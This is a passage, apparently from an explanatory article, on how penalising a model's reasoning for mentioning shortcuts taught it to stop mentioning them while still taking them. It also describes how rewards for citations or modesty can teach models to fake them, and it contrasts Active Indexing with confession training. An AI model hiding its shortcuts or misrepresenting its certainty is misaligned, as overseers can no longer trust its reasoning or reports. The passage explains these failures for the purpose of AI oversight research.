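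The change made the reasoning much less useful as evidence of whether the model had taken a shortcut. If we assume that the model never mentioned a shortcut it had not taken, its reasoning was at first about nine times as likely to mention no shortcut when it had taken none as when it had taken one. By the end, it was less than three times as likely. The penalty also left the behaviour slightly worse.

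A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts, but it is often easier to stop mentioning them. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same problem should arise with any reward for how an account looks. If graders prefer answers with citations, a model can learn to add citations without learning where its facts came from, and if they prefer modesty, it can learn to sound unsure of things it knows. Active Indexing largely avoids this because the researchers knew which document contained each fact and could train the model on the right title. Confession training has no such record of the right answers, so it depends on the truth remaining easier to support than a lie.
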